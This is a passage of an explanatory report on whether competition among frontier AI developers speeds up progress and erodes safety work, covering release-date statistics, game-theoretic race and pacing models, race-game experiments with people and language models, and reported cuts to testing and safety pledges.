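OpenAI replaced its own model in seven or eight of the 17 changes, according to Epoch's published scores. The length of a lead also depends on how many releases companies split their progress into. If every developer released half of each improvement as soon as it was ready and the other half a few weeks later, the lead would change hands more often, but the models would be no better at the end of the year.

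### No break at the end of 2022

Epoch AI estimates that the best available capability score rose by about 8 points a year from December 2021 to 8 April 2024, and by about 15 points a year from then until December 2025. It fitted two connected straight lines to the best score at each date, testing 5,000 possible dates for the change of pace and choosing the one that fitted best. If ChatGPT had set off a race that immediately sped up progress, the faster rise should have started around the end of 2022.

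When Epoch repeated this on resampled data, 90% of the estimates for the break fell between 17 March 2023 and 19 August 2024. November 2022 was a candidate date but is outside that range. Progress on a separate measure from the research organisation METR, which tracks how long a task AI systems can complete, also sped up, by 40% in October 2024. Neither capability series has a break at the end of 2022. Talk of AI on companies' earnings calls jumped around then, but that doesn't measure how good the models were.

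The missing break doesn't rule out an effect of ChatGPT. A company that reacted by ordering chips and hiring researchers in early 2023 might have seen few results until 2024. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and in the year after GPT-4's release the best score rose by less than one point. An acceleration in April 2024 is about what one would expect if rivalry took a year or more to produce better models.

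Only 17 models set a new record in those four years, too few to settle this. Epoch warns that scores from before 2023 are especially uncertain. It also compared its two lines only with a single straight line, not with a curve that steepens gradually. If progress had been speeding up all along, there might be no single turning point to explain.

### Rivalry, technology or demand

The speed-up has at least three possible causes. If rivalry is responsible, companies should change their plans when they hear news of a competitor, and should hurry most when leads are short. OpenAI's code red fits the first prediction, and the near-standstill during GPT-4's long lead is compatible with the second. But the near-standstill could also have happened because OpenAI did not yet have anything much better to release and everyone else needed a year to catch up.

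Frontier developers also buy similar chips, read the same papers and hire from the same small group of people. On this view, they share a technical trend, so several should reach similar results at similar times even if none knew what the others were doing. The pace should also change after new methods appear. Epoch connects the acceleration with reasoning models, and METR's date of October 2024 fits that well. Epoch's own date fits less well, because OpenAI released o1-preview three weeks after the end of the range Epoch gave for the break.

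Open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. A lag this short could mean that all developers are following the same technical trend or that the makers of open-weight models are copying the leaders, and the lag alone does little to show which.

If customer demand is the main cause, progress should follow sales, with or without competitors. Anthropic's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, so demand could explain much of the recent pace of progress. It is a weaker explanation for a speed-up that began in April 2024, when Anthropic sold comparatively little and depended on money from investors who expected sales later.

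Competitive pressure also depends partly on demand, because a competitor is a threat only if customers are willing to leave, and they seem to be. On Vercel, a platform that lets software developers route requests to different models, open models processed 13% of the text in April 2026 and more than half in August, TechCentral.ie reported. Nearly two-thirds of the money spent there still went to Anthropic. A company in this position has reason to improve its models both to serve its customers and to fend off competitors, and its release dates would look much the same either way.

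### When two releases coincide

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex the same day. On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, and two days later OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra. With releases this frequent, some will fall close together by chance, so these pairs don't prove that the companies time their releases against each other.

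If a rival makes eight major releases a year on random days, each has a 360/365 chance of falling outside the five-day window from two days before a given release to two days after it. The chance that all eight fall outside the window is (360/365)⁸, or about 0.90. So about 10% of releases would have a rival's release within two days even if the two companies ignored each other.

Epoch AI's data include nine Anthropic releases between August 2025 and June 2026, when OpenAI was making about eight major releases a year. Two of the nine came within two days of an OpenAI release. They were Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.1, which came out on 5 August 2025, two days before GPT-5. By chance alone, there would be about one such pair on average, and two or more nearly a quarter of the time. There would be at least one same-day pair about 18% of the time.

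The September pair can't fairly be added to this count on its own, because it was chosen for being a match. Adding it would make the result look more impressive, since three matches out of ten would happen by chance only about 7% of the time. A fair count would also have to include every other Anthropic release since June, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5, whether or not OpenAI had released anything around the same time.

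The 10% figure is probably too low because companies usually release models on working days, which raises the chance of a match to about 14% for a Wednesday release. Someone who counts a match with any of four rivals, each making eight releases a year, should expect one for more than a third of releases.

The same problem affects looser claims. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-ranking company Arena, told Reuters that whenever Anthropic releases something, "the bet will be that OpenAI is soon to follow", and vice versa. But if a company made eight releases a year at random times, its next release would come within 32 days half the time, so the bet would often be right even if the companies ignored each other. A better test would use a complete list of dates to check whether the gap between an Anthropic release and the next OpenAI release tends to be shorter than the gap between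 that Anthropic release and the previous OpenAI one.

Even a convincing pattern in launch dates would mostly be evidence about scheduling. No company can train a frontier model in two days, so a company that matches a rival's launch must already have a model finished or nearly finished. It may be timing the release to share the headlines, or it may be cutting short the remaining work. Only the second would mean that competition had made the company less careful, and the dates alone aren't enough to tell which happened.

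## Why a race can make developers less careful: models and experiments

Competition can lead a company to take a risk that it understands and would rather avoid. Release dates reveal little about whether this is happening. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show what prizes, dangers and knowledge of each other would lead companies to take such risks. It can't establish that OpenAI or Google is in that position.

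### A two-player game

Suppose two companies are each building a powerful AI system. Each can either go slowly, with full safety testing, or race. Each company values winning at 100, a win by its rival at 40 and a disaster at 0. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, it always wins. The chance of a disaster, which would ruin both companies, is 5% if both go slowly, 30% if one races and 40% if both do.

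If both companies go slowly, each can expect 95% of the average of 100 and 40, or 66.5. A company that races alone can expect 70% of 100, or 70, while its rival can expect 70% of 40, or 28. If both race, each can expect 60% of 70, or 42. Racing is therefore the better choice whether the rival goes slowly (70 against 66.5) or races (42 against 28). Both companies race, even though they judge the danger correctly and each could expect 66.5 if both went slowly. This is an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player gains by changing its own choice alone, and it makes a disaster eight times as likely as when both go slowly.

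If the risk when only one company races is 40% instead of 30%, a lone racer expects 60, so a company with a slow rival does better to go slowly too. But a company whose rival is racing expects 24 if it goes slowly and 42 if it races, because the risk is 40% either way and slowing down only gives up the chance of winning. Each company's best choice is to match the other, so the game has two equilibria, a good one in which both go slowly and a bad one in which both race.

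If the risk when both companies race also rises, to 80%, a company whose rival is racing expects 14 from racing too and 24 from staying slow. Staying slow is then the better choice whatever the rival does.

| Company's choice | Rival's choice | Original risks | 40% if one races | 40% if one races, 80% if both do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Slow | 66.5 | 66.5 | 66.5 |
| Race | Slow | 70 | 60 | 60 |
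| Slow | Race | 28 | 24 | 24 |
| Race | Race | 42 | 42 | 14 |

With the original risks, each company would do best to break a promise to go slowly, even if it were certain that its rival would keep the same promise. In the matching game, a company that trusted its rival would have no reason to break it. But going slowly would be the better choice only if the company put the chance that its rival would race below about 27%.

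More danger doesn't always make both sides careful. If the risk rose to 80% when both raced but stayed at 30% when only one did, each company would want to race only if the other went slowly. Each would then have a reason to convince its rival that it would never stop racing.

Lowering the stakes, like raising the danger, can lead both companies to go slowly. With the original risks, suppose each company valued its rival's win at 80 instead of 40, perhaps because it owned shares in the rival. If the rival went slowly, going slowly would be worth 85.5 and racing 70. If the rival raced, going slowly would be worth 56 and racing 54. Going slowly would be the better choice in both cases, though only slightly in the second.

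### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) models a race among any number of teams, each of which chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and µ. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner's safety level is *s*, its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

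A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and when it is 1, each regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. The companies in the original two-player game had an enmity of 0.6. The number µ measures how much ability matters compared with skimping on safety. When µ is small, almost any team can win by being reckless enough.

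The equilibrium is easiest to find if no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the gain is ε*se*/µ. The cost arises in the cases where the team would have won anyway and is now slightly more likely to cause a disaster, which comes to ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, at

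*s* = µ/(*en*),

or at complete safety if that number is above 1.

In this formula, more teams and more enmity both raise the risk of disaster. A team with many rivals will probably lose anyway, so it has less to lose by being reckless. Enmity makes beating the others more valuable. With µ at 1 and full enmity, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60% for five.

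Information about rivals can make matters worse. If everyone's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, but the runner-up limits how careful the leader can be. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ. The runner-up can overtake it by choosing a safety level lower than the leader's by slightly more than Δ, and will gain from doing so unless the leader's own safety level is at most Δ/*e*. With full enmity and a lead of 0.3, the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take less care to compensate for being behind.

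Armstrong and colleagues give a formula for each case. With µ at 2, the formulas imply these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

However, having more teams can reduce risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat many competitors. At µ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five. Publishing capabilities can also be safer than keeping them private when enmity and µ are both low. In all these cases, though, the risk is lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own.

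Frontier developers seem closest to the case with public capabilities, since they publish test scores and outsiders rank their models. Their leads are also short, with a median of about seven weeks on Epoch AI's index. Whether that is dangerously short depends on how long the precautions take. A developer with a seven-week lead could spend two extra weeks on testing without losing it, but not a year on research into whether a model is pursuing the goals its makers intended.

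The claim about the number of competitors has some independent support. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a recent model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also implies that a more fragmented industry puts more of a fixed pool of resources into speed. But in both models, each team decides only once. Real companies watch one another for years and can respond, which could make cooperation easier.

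### Pacing without a regulator

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modeled companies that can respond. They published the model in September, shortly after Dario Amodei called for pacing, which means holding the growth of capabilities to a rate that safety work can match. They asked when two companies interested only in profit would pace themselves without a government making them.

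At every moment, each company chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or society's preparedness, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Only while the more capable company is above the threshold can a disaster strike, at any time, and permanently end both companies' profits. The hazard, or yearly rate of disasters, either stays constant or grows as the leader gets further above the threshold. Two companies that both start at the threshold can stay safe by both developing at speed *g*.

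A company's profit grows at rate α with each unit of its own capability and shrinks at rate β with each unit of its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both earn more when they advance together. If both pace, their profits grow by *g*(α − β) a year. With future profits discounted at a rate *r*, pacing forever is worth

1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β))

times a company's current yearly profit. If both race, profits grow faster, by α − β a year, but a disaster may end them. Racing forever is worth

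1 / (*r* − (α − β) + λ),

where λ is the effective hazard. This is the constant yearly hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth exactly what it is worth under the true hazard, which may change as the companies advance.

Joint pacing is worth more than joint racing when the hazard λ is greater than (1 − *g*)(α − β), the extra growth that racing brings. If *g* is 0.5, α − β is 0.2 and the discount rate is 0.3, the break-even hazard is 10% a year. Pacing is then worth 5 years of current profit, while racing is worth about 6.7 years at a 5% hazard and 4 years at 15%.

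If the hazard rate is a constant 5% a year, the chance of a disaster within ten years is 39%, yet both companies would still prefer to race. Even a perfectly enforceable agreement, which would remove the need for trust, wouldn't help, because neither company would want to sign it. Each considers only its own losses from a disaster, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the companies also considered the harm to everyone else.

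### Why both outcomes can be stable

The break-even hazard determines which outcome the two companies would choose together, but whether an outcome lasts depends on what either company could gain by changing course alone.

Pacing can last only if the hazard is at or above the break-even level. Below that level, a company that starts racing earns at least as much as it would if both raced, whatever its rival does, because neither can develop faster than speed 1. At or above it, pacing can last because a company that starts racing must expect its rival to race too.

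Racing, however, remains an equilibrium until the effective hazard passes a higher cutoff, (1 − *g*)α. This cutoff contains α rather than α − β because a company that gives up a unit of capability alone loses the profit from its own progress and still suffers the harm from its rival's. When both companies give up a unit, each loses the same profit but avoids that harm.

The example so far fixed only the difference between α and β. If α is 0.3 and β is 0.1, the upper cutoff is 15%, so both racing and pacing are stable at any hazard from 10% to 15%. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.3, the upper cutoff is 25%. At a 20% hazard, those companies would value pacing at 5 years of profit and racing at 3.3, but each would still race if it expected the other to race.

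A company that slows down alone achieves little in such a race. If the two companies are level and the rival keeps racing, the rival determines the danger, as in the two-player matching game. A company that is ahead can reduce the danger by waiting, but only until the other catches up. Fudenberg and Koh worked out an example in which a slightly leading company paces until its rival draws level and then races again. It earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced throughout, so it rejects the slowdown, even though the same slowdown would lead to permanent safety if the rival were willing to pace after catching up. Above the upper cutoff, a leader gains from a brief slowdown even against a rival that never stops, so always racing is no longer an equilibrium.

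In the model's pacing strategy, a company that is behind races until it catches up, and the leader decides when to wait for it. They pace together only once they are level. A real agreement like this would let the weaker developer go at full speed while the stronger one held back, and the stronger one's shareholders might object.

A pause is also less attractive if it starts after the companies have passed the threshold, because their existing models stay dangerous and their profits stop growing until safety work catches up. With the same numbers and a constant hazard of 15%, two companies that are level would wait only if safety work needed less than about a year to catch up. At 25%, they would wait up to about two years. If safety work needed longer than that, both would rather race, even though both would have preferred pacing if they had started it earlier.

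Faster safety work helps in this model. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the break-even hazard from 10% to 4%. But if the hazard grows steadily with the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety work advances almost as fast as the companies can.

### Hidden capabilities

Companies usually have models that outsiders haven't seen. Fudenberg and Koh represented this with a lag between when a company makes progress and when it deploys it. Until then, the progress is invisible to the company's rival and doesn't affect profits or danger. A company that secretly breaks a pacing arrangement can race for the whole lag before its rival finds out. The rival can then race too, but no faster than the first company, so it never catches up.

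With α at 0.3, β at 0.1 and a constant hazard of 12%, pacing is sustainable with a lag of up to about 2.4 years. At 10.5%, just above the break-even hazard, the longest sustainable lag is only about six months. A lag of that length is plausible, since OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after it finished training the model. Once the effective hazard reaches the upper cutoff, pacing is sustainable with any lag.

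Companies could therefore benefit from letting an outside evaluator see their unreleased models, since each could then respond sooner if the other abandoned the agreed pace. Armstrong and colleagues found that information about rivals increases the danger, but in their model a company learns how close its rival is just before making its only decision, so it can use the information only to decide how many corners to cut. In the later model, a company can make its restraint conditional on its rival's. An evaluator might make this possible while revealing less about how close the rivals are, by reporting whether each company was keeping to the agreed pace but not how good its models were.

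In a companion model from July 2026, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), companies can't restart once they have stopped. If each learns of the other's progress only through very noisy signals, they can keep racing forever, because news that one has stopped would reach the other too slowly for it to reciprocate. If the companies have too little confidence that their rivals are rational, every equilibrium in the model ends in disaster.

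*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner gets almost all the benefit and a catastrophe would harm every company equally, whoever caused it. A company deciding whether to move just ahead of its rival faces the same catastrophe either way, so even a very large one does not deter it. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, by contrast, companies already earn profits that a disaster would end, and joint restraint can protect those profits. How much reason companies have to hold back therefore depends largely on whether frontier AI is a growing business they want to keep or a contest for one enormous prize.

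### A race with human players

Researchers have begun to test this reasoning on people, using a game adapted from an earlier model. In that model, from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), many developers compete in pairs and tend to copy whoever is doing well. Unsafe developers move *s* times as fast but have a probability *p* of losing everything in a setback. If the final prize is large and can be won soon, developers as a group are better off all being safe when *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. But unsafe development still spreads if *p* is below 1 − 1/(3*s*), because an unsafe developer who meets a safe one takes the whole prize.

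If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, unsafe development spreads whenever the risk is between 33% and 78%, even though safety is better for the group. Below 33%, the developers do better if everyone is unsafe, and Han and colleagues warn that regulation could then do harm. That conclusion is based only on the developers' own payoffs. In longer races, where income along the way matters more than the final prize, they found that safe development usually spreads without regulation.

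In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to play a version of this game in pairs, as rival companies. They analysed the choices of 338 people in 172 pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps and also paid more in that round. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The company that went furthest won a prize worth £2.

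A winner who had chosen Unsafe could lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk set at 10%, 60% or 90% for each pair. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds would have a 30% chance of losing everything. Losers kept what they had earned.

The players responded to the danger much less than the theory predicted. They chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 56% when it was 60% and 56% when it was 90%. An evolutionary model of the same game predicted about 99%, 98% and 2%. The researchers had preregistered the hypothesis that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. Players' taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict Unsafe choices either. The researchers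 added the 10% group only after seeing the results from the other two.

The rival's previous move was a better predictor of a player's choice. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high after the rival had chosen Unsafe, depending on the analysis. The researchers caution that this pattern, which looks like race dynamics, doesn't isolate cause and effect. They found it while exploring the data, after their original predictions had failed.

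The evidence for the finding in the paper's title, that players who were behind chose Unsafe more, is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. The p-value was 0.048, which means that if position had no effect, chance would produce an association at least this strong about one time in twenty. In a similar analysis that left out each player's first choice, the p-value was 0.113, above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. After rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, with players who were ahead slightly more likely to choose it again.

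Even if falling behind did make players take more risks, the effect would be hard to detect, because choosing Unsafe moves a player ahead and so people who like taking risks tend to become the leaders. An experiment could separate a habit of taking risks from a reaction to falling behind by giving some players a random head start.

### The same race with language models

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the game to seven language models. Each model played against copies of itself in 30 races, and the researchers compared the first five rounds with those of the human players. The share of Unsafe choices was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, which was close to the human figure of 56%. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

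The models reacted differently to falling behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. But when the researchers described its company's executive as comfortable with risk, it chose Unsafe less often in last place (50%) than in the lead (63%). GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85% of the time regardless of its position. As with people, a model's earlier choices affect its position, so these differences can't show that position caused the behaviour.

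Wording had a much larger effect than position. Changing the description of the executive from very cautious to very fond of risk raised the rate of Unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Language models may not even follow the game. Pham and colleagues separately tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. They didn't run that test on the seven models in the main comparison, so it's unclear how well those understood the game.

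The human experiment is therefore slightly more useful than the other for thinking about companies, but its players risked only a couple of pounds on a game lasting a few minutes, and a setback harmed only the player who suffered it. A chief executive has months to decide, advisers who may object and a reputation to protect. Even so, the players tended to match each other, as the theory predicts for a game with two stable outcomes, and this is at least consistent with OpenAI's hurried response to a rumour about Anthropic in 2022.

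### How real companies may differ

Unlike AI developers, the players in these models know the risks and agree about them. With the numbers used above, a company that puts the hazard of racing at 5% a year will want to race, even if it is not reckless or greedy, while one that puts it at 15% will want both companies to pace. An agreement to pace would fail because the first company would leave it, even if the second were right about the danger. More evidence about risk could therefore help pacing as much as more trust would.

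Most of these models also assume that safety work only slows a company down, but some of it improves the product. The training that makes a language model follow instructions also makes it more useful, and business customers may pay more for a model that behaves predictably. Competition could produce a race to the top in this kind of safety work. The models apply best to precautions that customers can't see or don't value, such as a long investigation of a rare but catastrophic failure.

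*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* assumes that safety work advances at the same speed whatever the companies do. In practice, developers pay for much of that work and carry it out on their newest models. A pause might slow safety work if it cut their income or kept researchers from studying more advanced systems. It might also speed safety work up if a company moved staff and chips from building models to studying them. The paper's model can't show which effect would be larger, and much of the disagreement about pausing depends on that.

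Pausing may also cost a company more in practice than in the model, where a company that pauses loses only growth and can restart whenever it likes. Anthropic, for example, must pay for most of the chips it has reserved even if it trains nothing on them. The model also leaves out a saving, because a company that pauses avoids some of the cost of developing its next AI system.

The model assumes that a disaster ends every developer's profits at the same moment. Such a disaster would be unusual, though people who worry about superintelligence have this kind in mind. A company would have more reason to be careful than the model implies if an accident mainly harmed the company itself, through lawsuits and lost customers, and less reason if it mainly harmed the public.

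In reality, there are also more than two developers, they are unequal, and some own stakes in others. Google's stake in Anthropic, for instance, is equivalent to slightly lower enmity. Pacing is harder with more companies, because one that stays out can keep the danger rising, and a new one can enter while the others wait, as xAI did in 2023.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results might extend to competition between the United States and China. The important difference would be how much each side loses from the other's progress (β), which is nearly as large as α in a contest for relative power. With α at 0.3, β at 0.29 and *g* still at 0.5, joint pacing would be better for both sides at any hazard above 0.5% a year, but racing would remain stable up to 15%. Two states in that position would have more to gain from an agreement than two companies in a growing market, and they could remain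 stuck in a race over a much wider range of risks.

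## What competition has done to safety work

Game theory explains why a company might take less care under competition, but showing that a company has done so requires evidence about particular decisions. That evidence must show that the company took less care than before, or less than it thought right, and that a rival was the reason. Journalists have documented short tests and late safety reports quite well, but a company without rivals might also have rushed. The companies' written policies refer openly to competitors, but they mostly describe what a company would do in a situation that may never arise.

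### Testing time

Before releasing a model, a developer tests it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and often lets outside specialists test it too. Testers can miss an ability if they have too little time to find the instructions or tools that bring it out.

OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July The Washington Post reported that some of OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressured to finish a new set of tests in time for the launch, and that the company had sent invitations to the launch party before it knew the results. The tests took about a week. An unnamed member of the testing team told the newspaper that this was long enough but conceded that the schedule was tight. A spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners.

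That September, The Wall Street Journal cited unnamed sources who said that executives had wanted to launch GPT-4o before Google's conference and had given the safety staff nine days. The sources also said that a later analysis had found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's own standards allowed. OpenAI maintained that the model had been safe to release. This is one of the clearest reported links between a rival and shorter testing, because insiders gave the motive and it doesn't have to be inferred from the timing. But the two sides agree only that the schedule was tight, and the evidence for the motive comes from anonymous sources.

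On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to evaluate its newest models from months to days, according to eight people familiar with the testing. The newspaper's sources blamed competition. Some testers of o3, a reasoning model then close to release, had less than a week. One person who had tested GPT-4 had six months to do so, and recalled that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. The six-month figure is consistent with the roughly seven months between the end of GPT-4's training and its release.

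OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. A few days after the newspaper's report, the company adopted a procedure of automated tests supplemented by in-depth reviews, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI's answer is reasonable, though incomplete. In 2022 testers were still inventing many of their methods, and software can now repeat in hours what once took people weeks. OpenAI also releases models far more often than it did then, so each is usually a smaller step from the last.

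The Financial Times report is therefore good evidence that testing became shorter, but weaker evidence that it became worse. Showing that it became worse would require finding dangers that the short tests missed and longer ones would have caught. The later finding about GPT-4o's persuasiveness would be an example, if the Journal's sources were right. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped requiring tests of whether its models could spread disinformation, which drew criticism (Fortune, 2025). No public evidence links that decision to competition with a rival.

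### Late and missing system cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published its model card, Google's name for a system card, on 16 April. In 2023 it had promised the White House to publish such a report for every significant new release. Google said the March version was experimental and the report would come with general availability. Google's leaders had turned to a similar label after ChatGPT's release, hoping for leniency.

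Other developers also launched models without system cards. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without one, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its system card about six weeks later.

These dates are better evidence than an unnamed employee's memory because anyone can check them, but they are weak evidence of motive. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group in Washington, called the thin documentation of Gemini 2.5 Pro a sign of a race to the bottom, but that was his interpretation. A late report also doesn't show that testing was late, and Google said it had tested the model before release. The delay did keep outsiders from checking the company's work while the model was new. Leads at the frontier last about seven weeks, so a three-week delay can cover nearly half the time a model is the best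 available.

### What the policies say about competitors

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards. When OpenAI announced the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* in 2025, it wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

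The argument for such a clause is that a developer's safeguards prevent less harm once a rival has none. If a criminal can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's unguarded model, OpenAI achieves little by refusing to help him. The argument is much weaker for accidents, because OpenAI's own model could do just as much damage by escaping, however badly a rival's model is contained.

The clause also makes the least careful developer more important. Suppose safeguards were scored from 0 to 100 for strength, with one developer at 20 and four at 80. If the four promised only to stay above the lowest, they could all drop to 21 without breaking the promise. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent a fall that steep, but OpenAI would judge whether the condition was met. Fortune reported criticism of the clause, citing Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute,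 a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

There is no sign that OpenAI has used the clause. In 2026 it still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, including internal practices that go beyond what the law requires.

Anthropic went further in changing its policy. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, it promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company justified this mainly by citing a collective action problem, in which the risk depends on what every frontier developer does and a company that slows down alone falls behind.

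Anthropic's explanation was that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors", which Anthropic kept in the July 2026 version. The newsletter Transformer reported that under the new policy Anthropic would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

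How big a change this was depends on how firm the old promise had been. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that the earlier policy plainly read as unconditional, so making it depend on other companies was a massive change. That is mostly right, but from October 2024 a footnote in the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

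Anthropic (2026) said the rewrite improved transparency, and parts of it did. The company must now publish regular reports on the risks of its models. According to Anthropic's list of changes, in April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the company's directors, the power to request outside reviews of those reports and to approve the company's choice of reviewers.

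These policies are the best evidence that rivalry affects safety commitments, because the companies wrote them and gave competitors as a reason. Anthropic's admission was also awkward for a company that uses its reputation for caution to recruit staff and sell its products. But a company that no longer wants to keep a burdensome promise looks better if it blames competitors. A company may also still take a precaution after weakening its promise to do so. Anthropic paused some of its training within six months of giving up its pledge to pause.

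### Resignations and expert opinion

Some employees have left because of how their companies handled safety. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned the week GPT-4o came out and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He was blaming commercial priorities, which a company without competitors could also have. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who left OpenAI in late 2024, addressed competition more directly, arguing that even if one laboratory wants to be responsible, others can cut corners to catch up, which makes everyone speed up.

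Jacob Coxon, a scientist, and Jon Benton left Anthropic in quick succession in late summer 2026. According to Business Standard, Coxon warned that Anthropic and its competitors were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control", and Benton accused AI companies of "underinvesting in safety". NDTV reported that Coxon left before he had earned the right to keep his shares.

Employees who resign over safety know the companies from the inside, and giving up shares makes their complaints more believable. But employees who think their company is careful enough rarely resign to say so, so departures are a biased sample of employee opinion. The reported complaints are also about the general direction of the industry, not about any specific test that a company skipped because a rival was about to release something.

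*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey of 272 experts about 24 risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and can change their answers. The experts gave "competitive dynamics" an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. They put the chance that competitive dynamics would lead to a catastrophe by late 2030 at 16.6% (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%) without new measures against AI risks, and at 7% if companies and governments took practical and cost-effective measures.

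Catastrophes here included events causing more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so Hurricane Katrina would have qualified on cost. The experts also had no agreed list of measures, so some may have pictured a few voluntary standards and others strict regulation.

The study can't show that competition has weakened safety work, because its definition of competitive dynamics already included a greater risk of releasing unsafe systems. The experts were judging how bad that would be. The definition also covered both AI developers and "state-like actors", so the 16.6% can't be divided between competition among companies and competition among states. Each expert rated only risks within their own expertise, but when everyone on the panel chose their three greatest worries, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common answers. Saeri and colleagues describe the probabilities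 as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated forecasts.

### The race to the top

Dario Amodei accepts that commercial competition can cause a race to the bottom, but he argues that it can also raise standards. Amodei (2026) gave an example from recruitment in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He wrote that after a few have done so, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Anthropic's whole strategy depends on this claim being true, but it is hard to check because he did not name a practice or a company.

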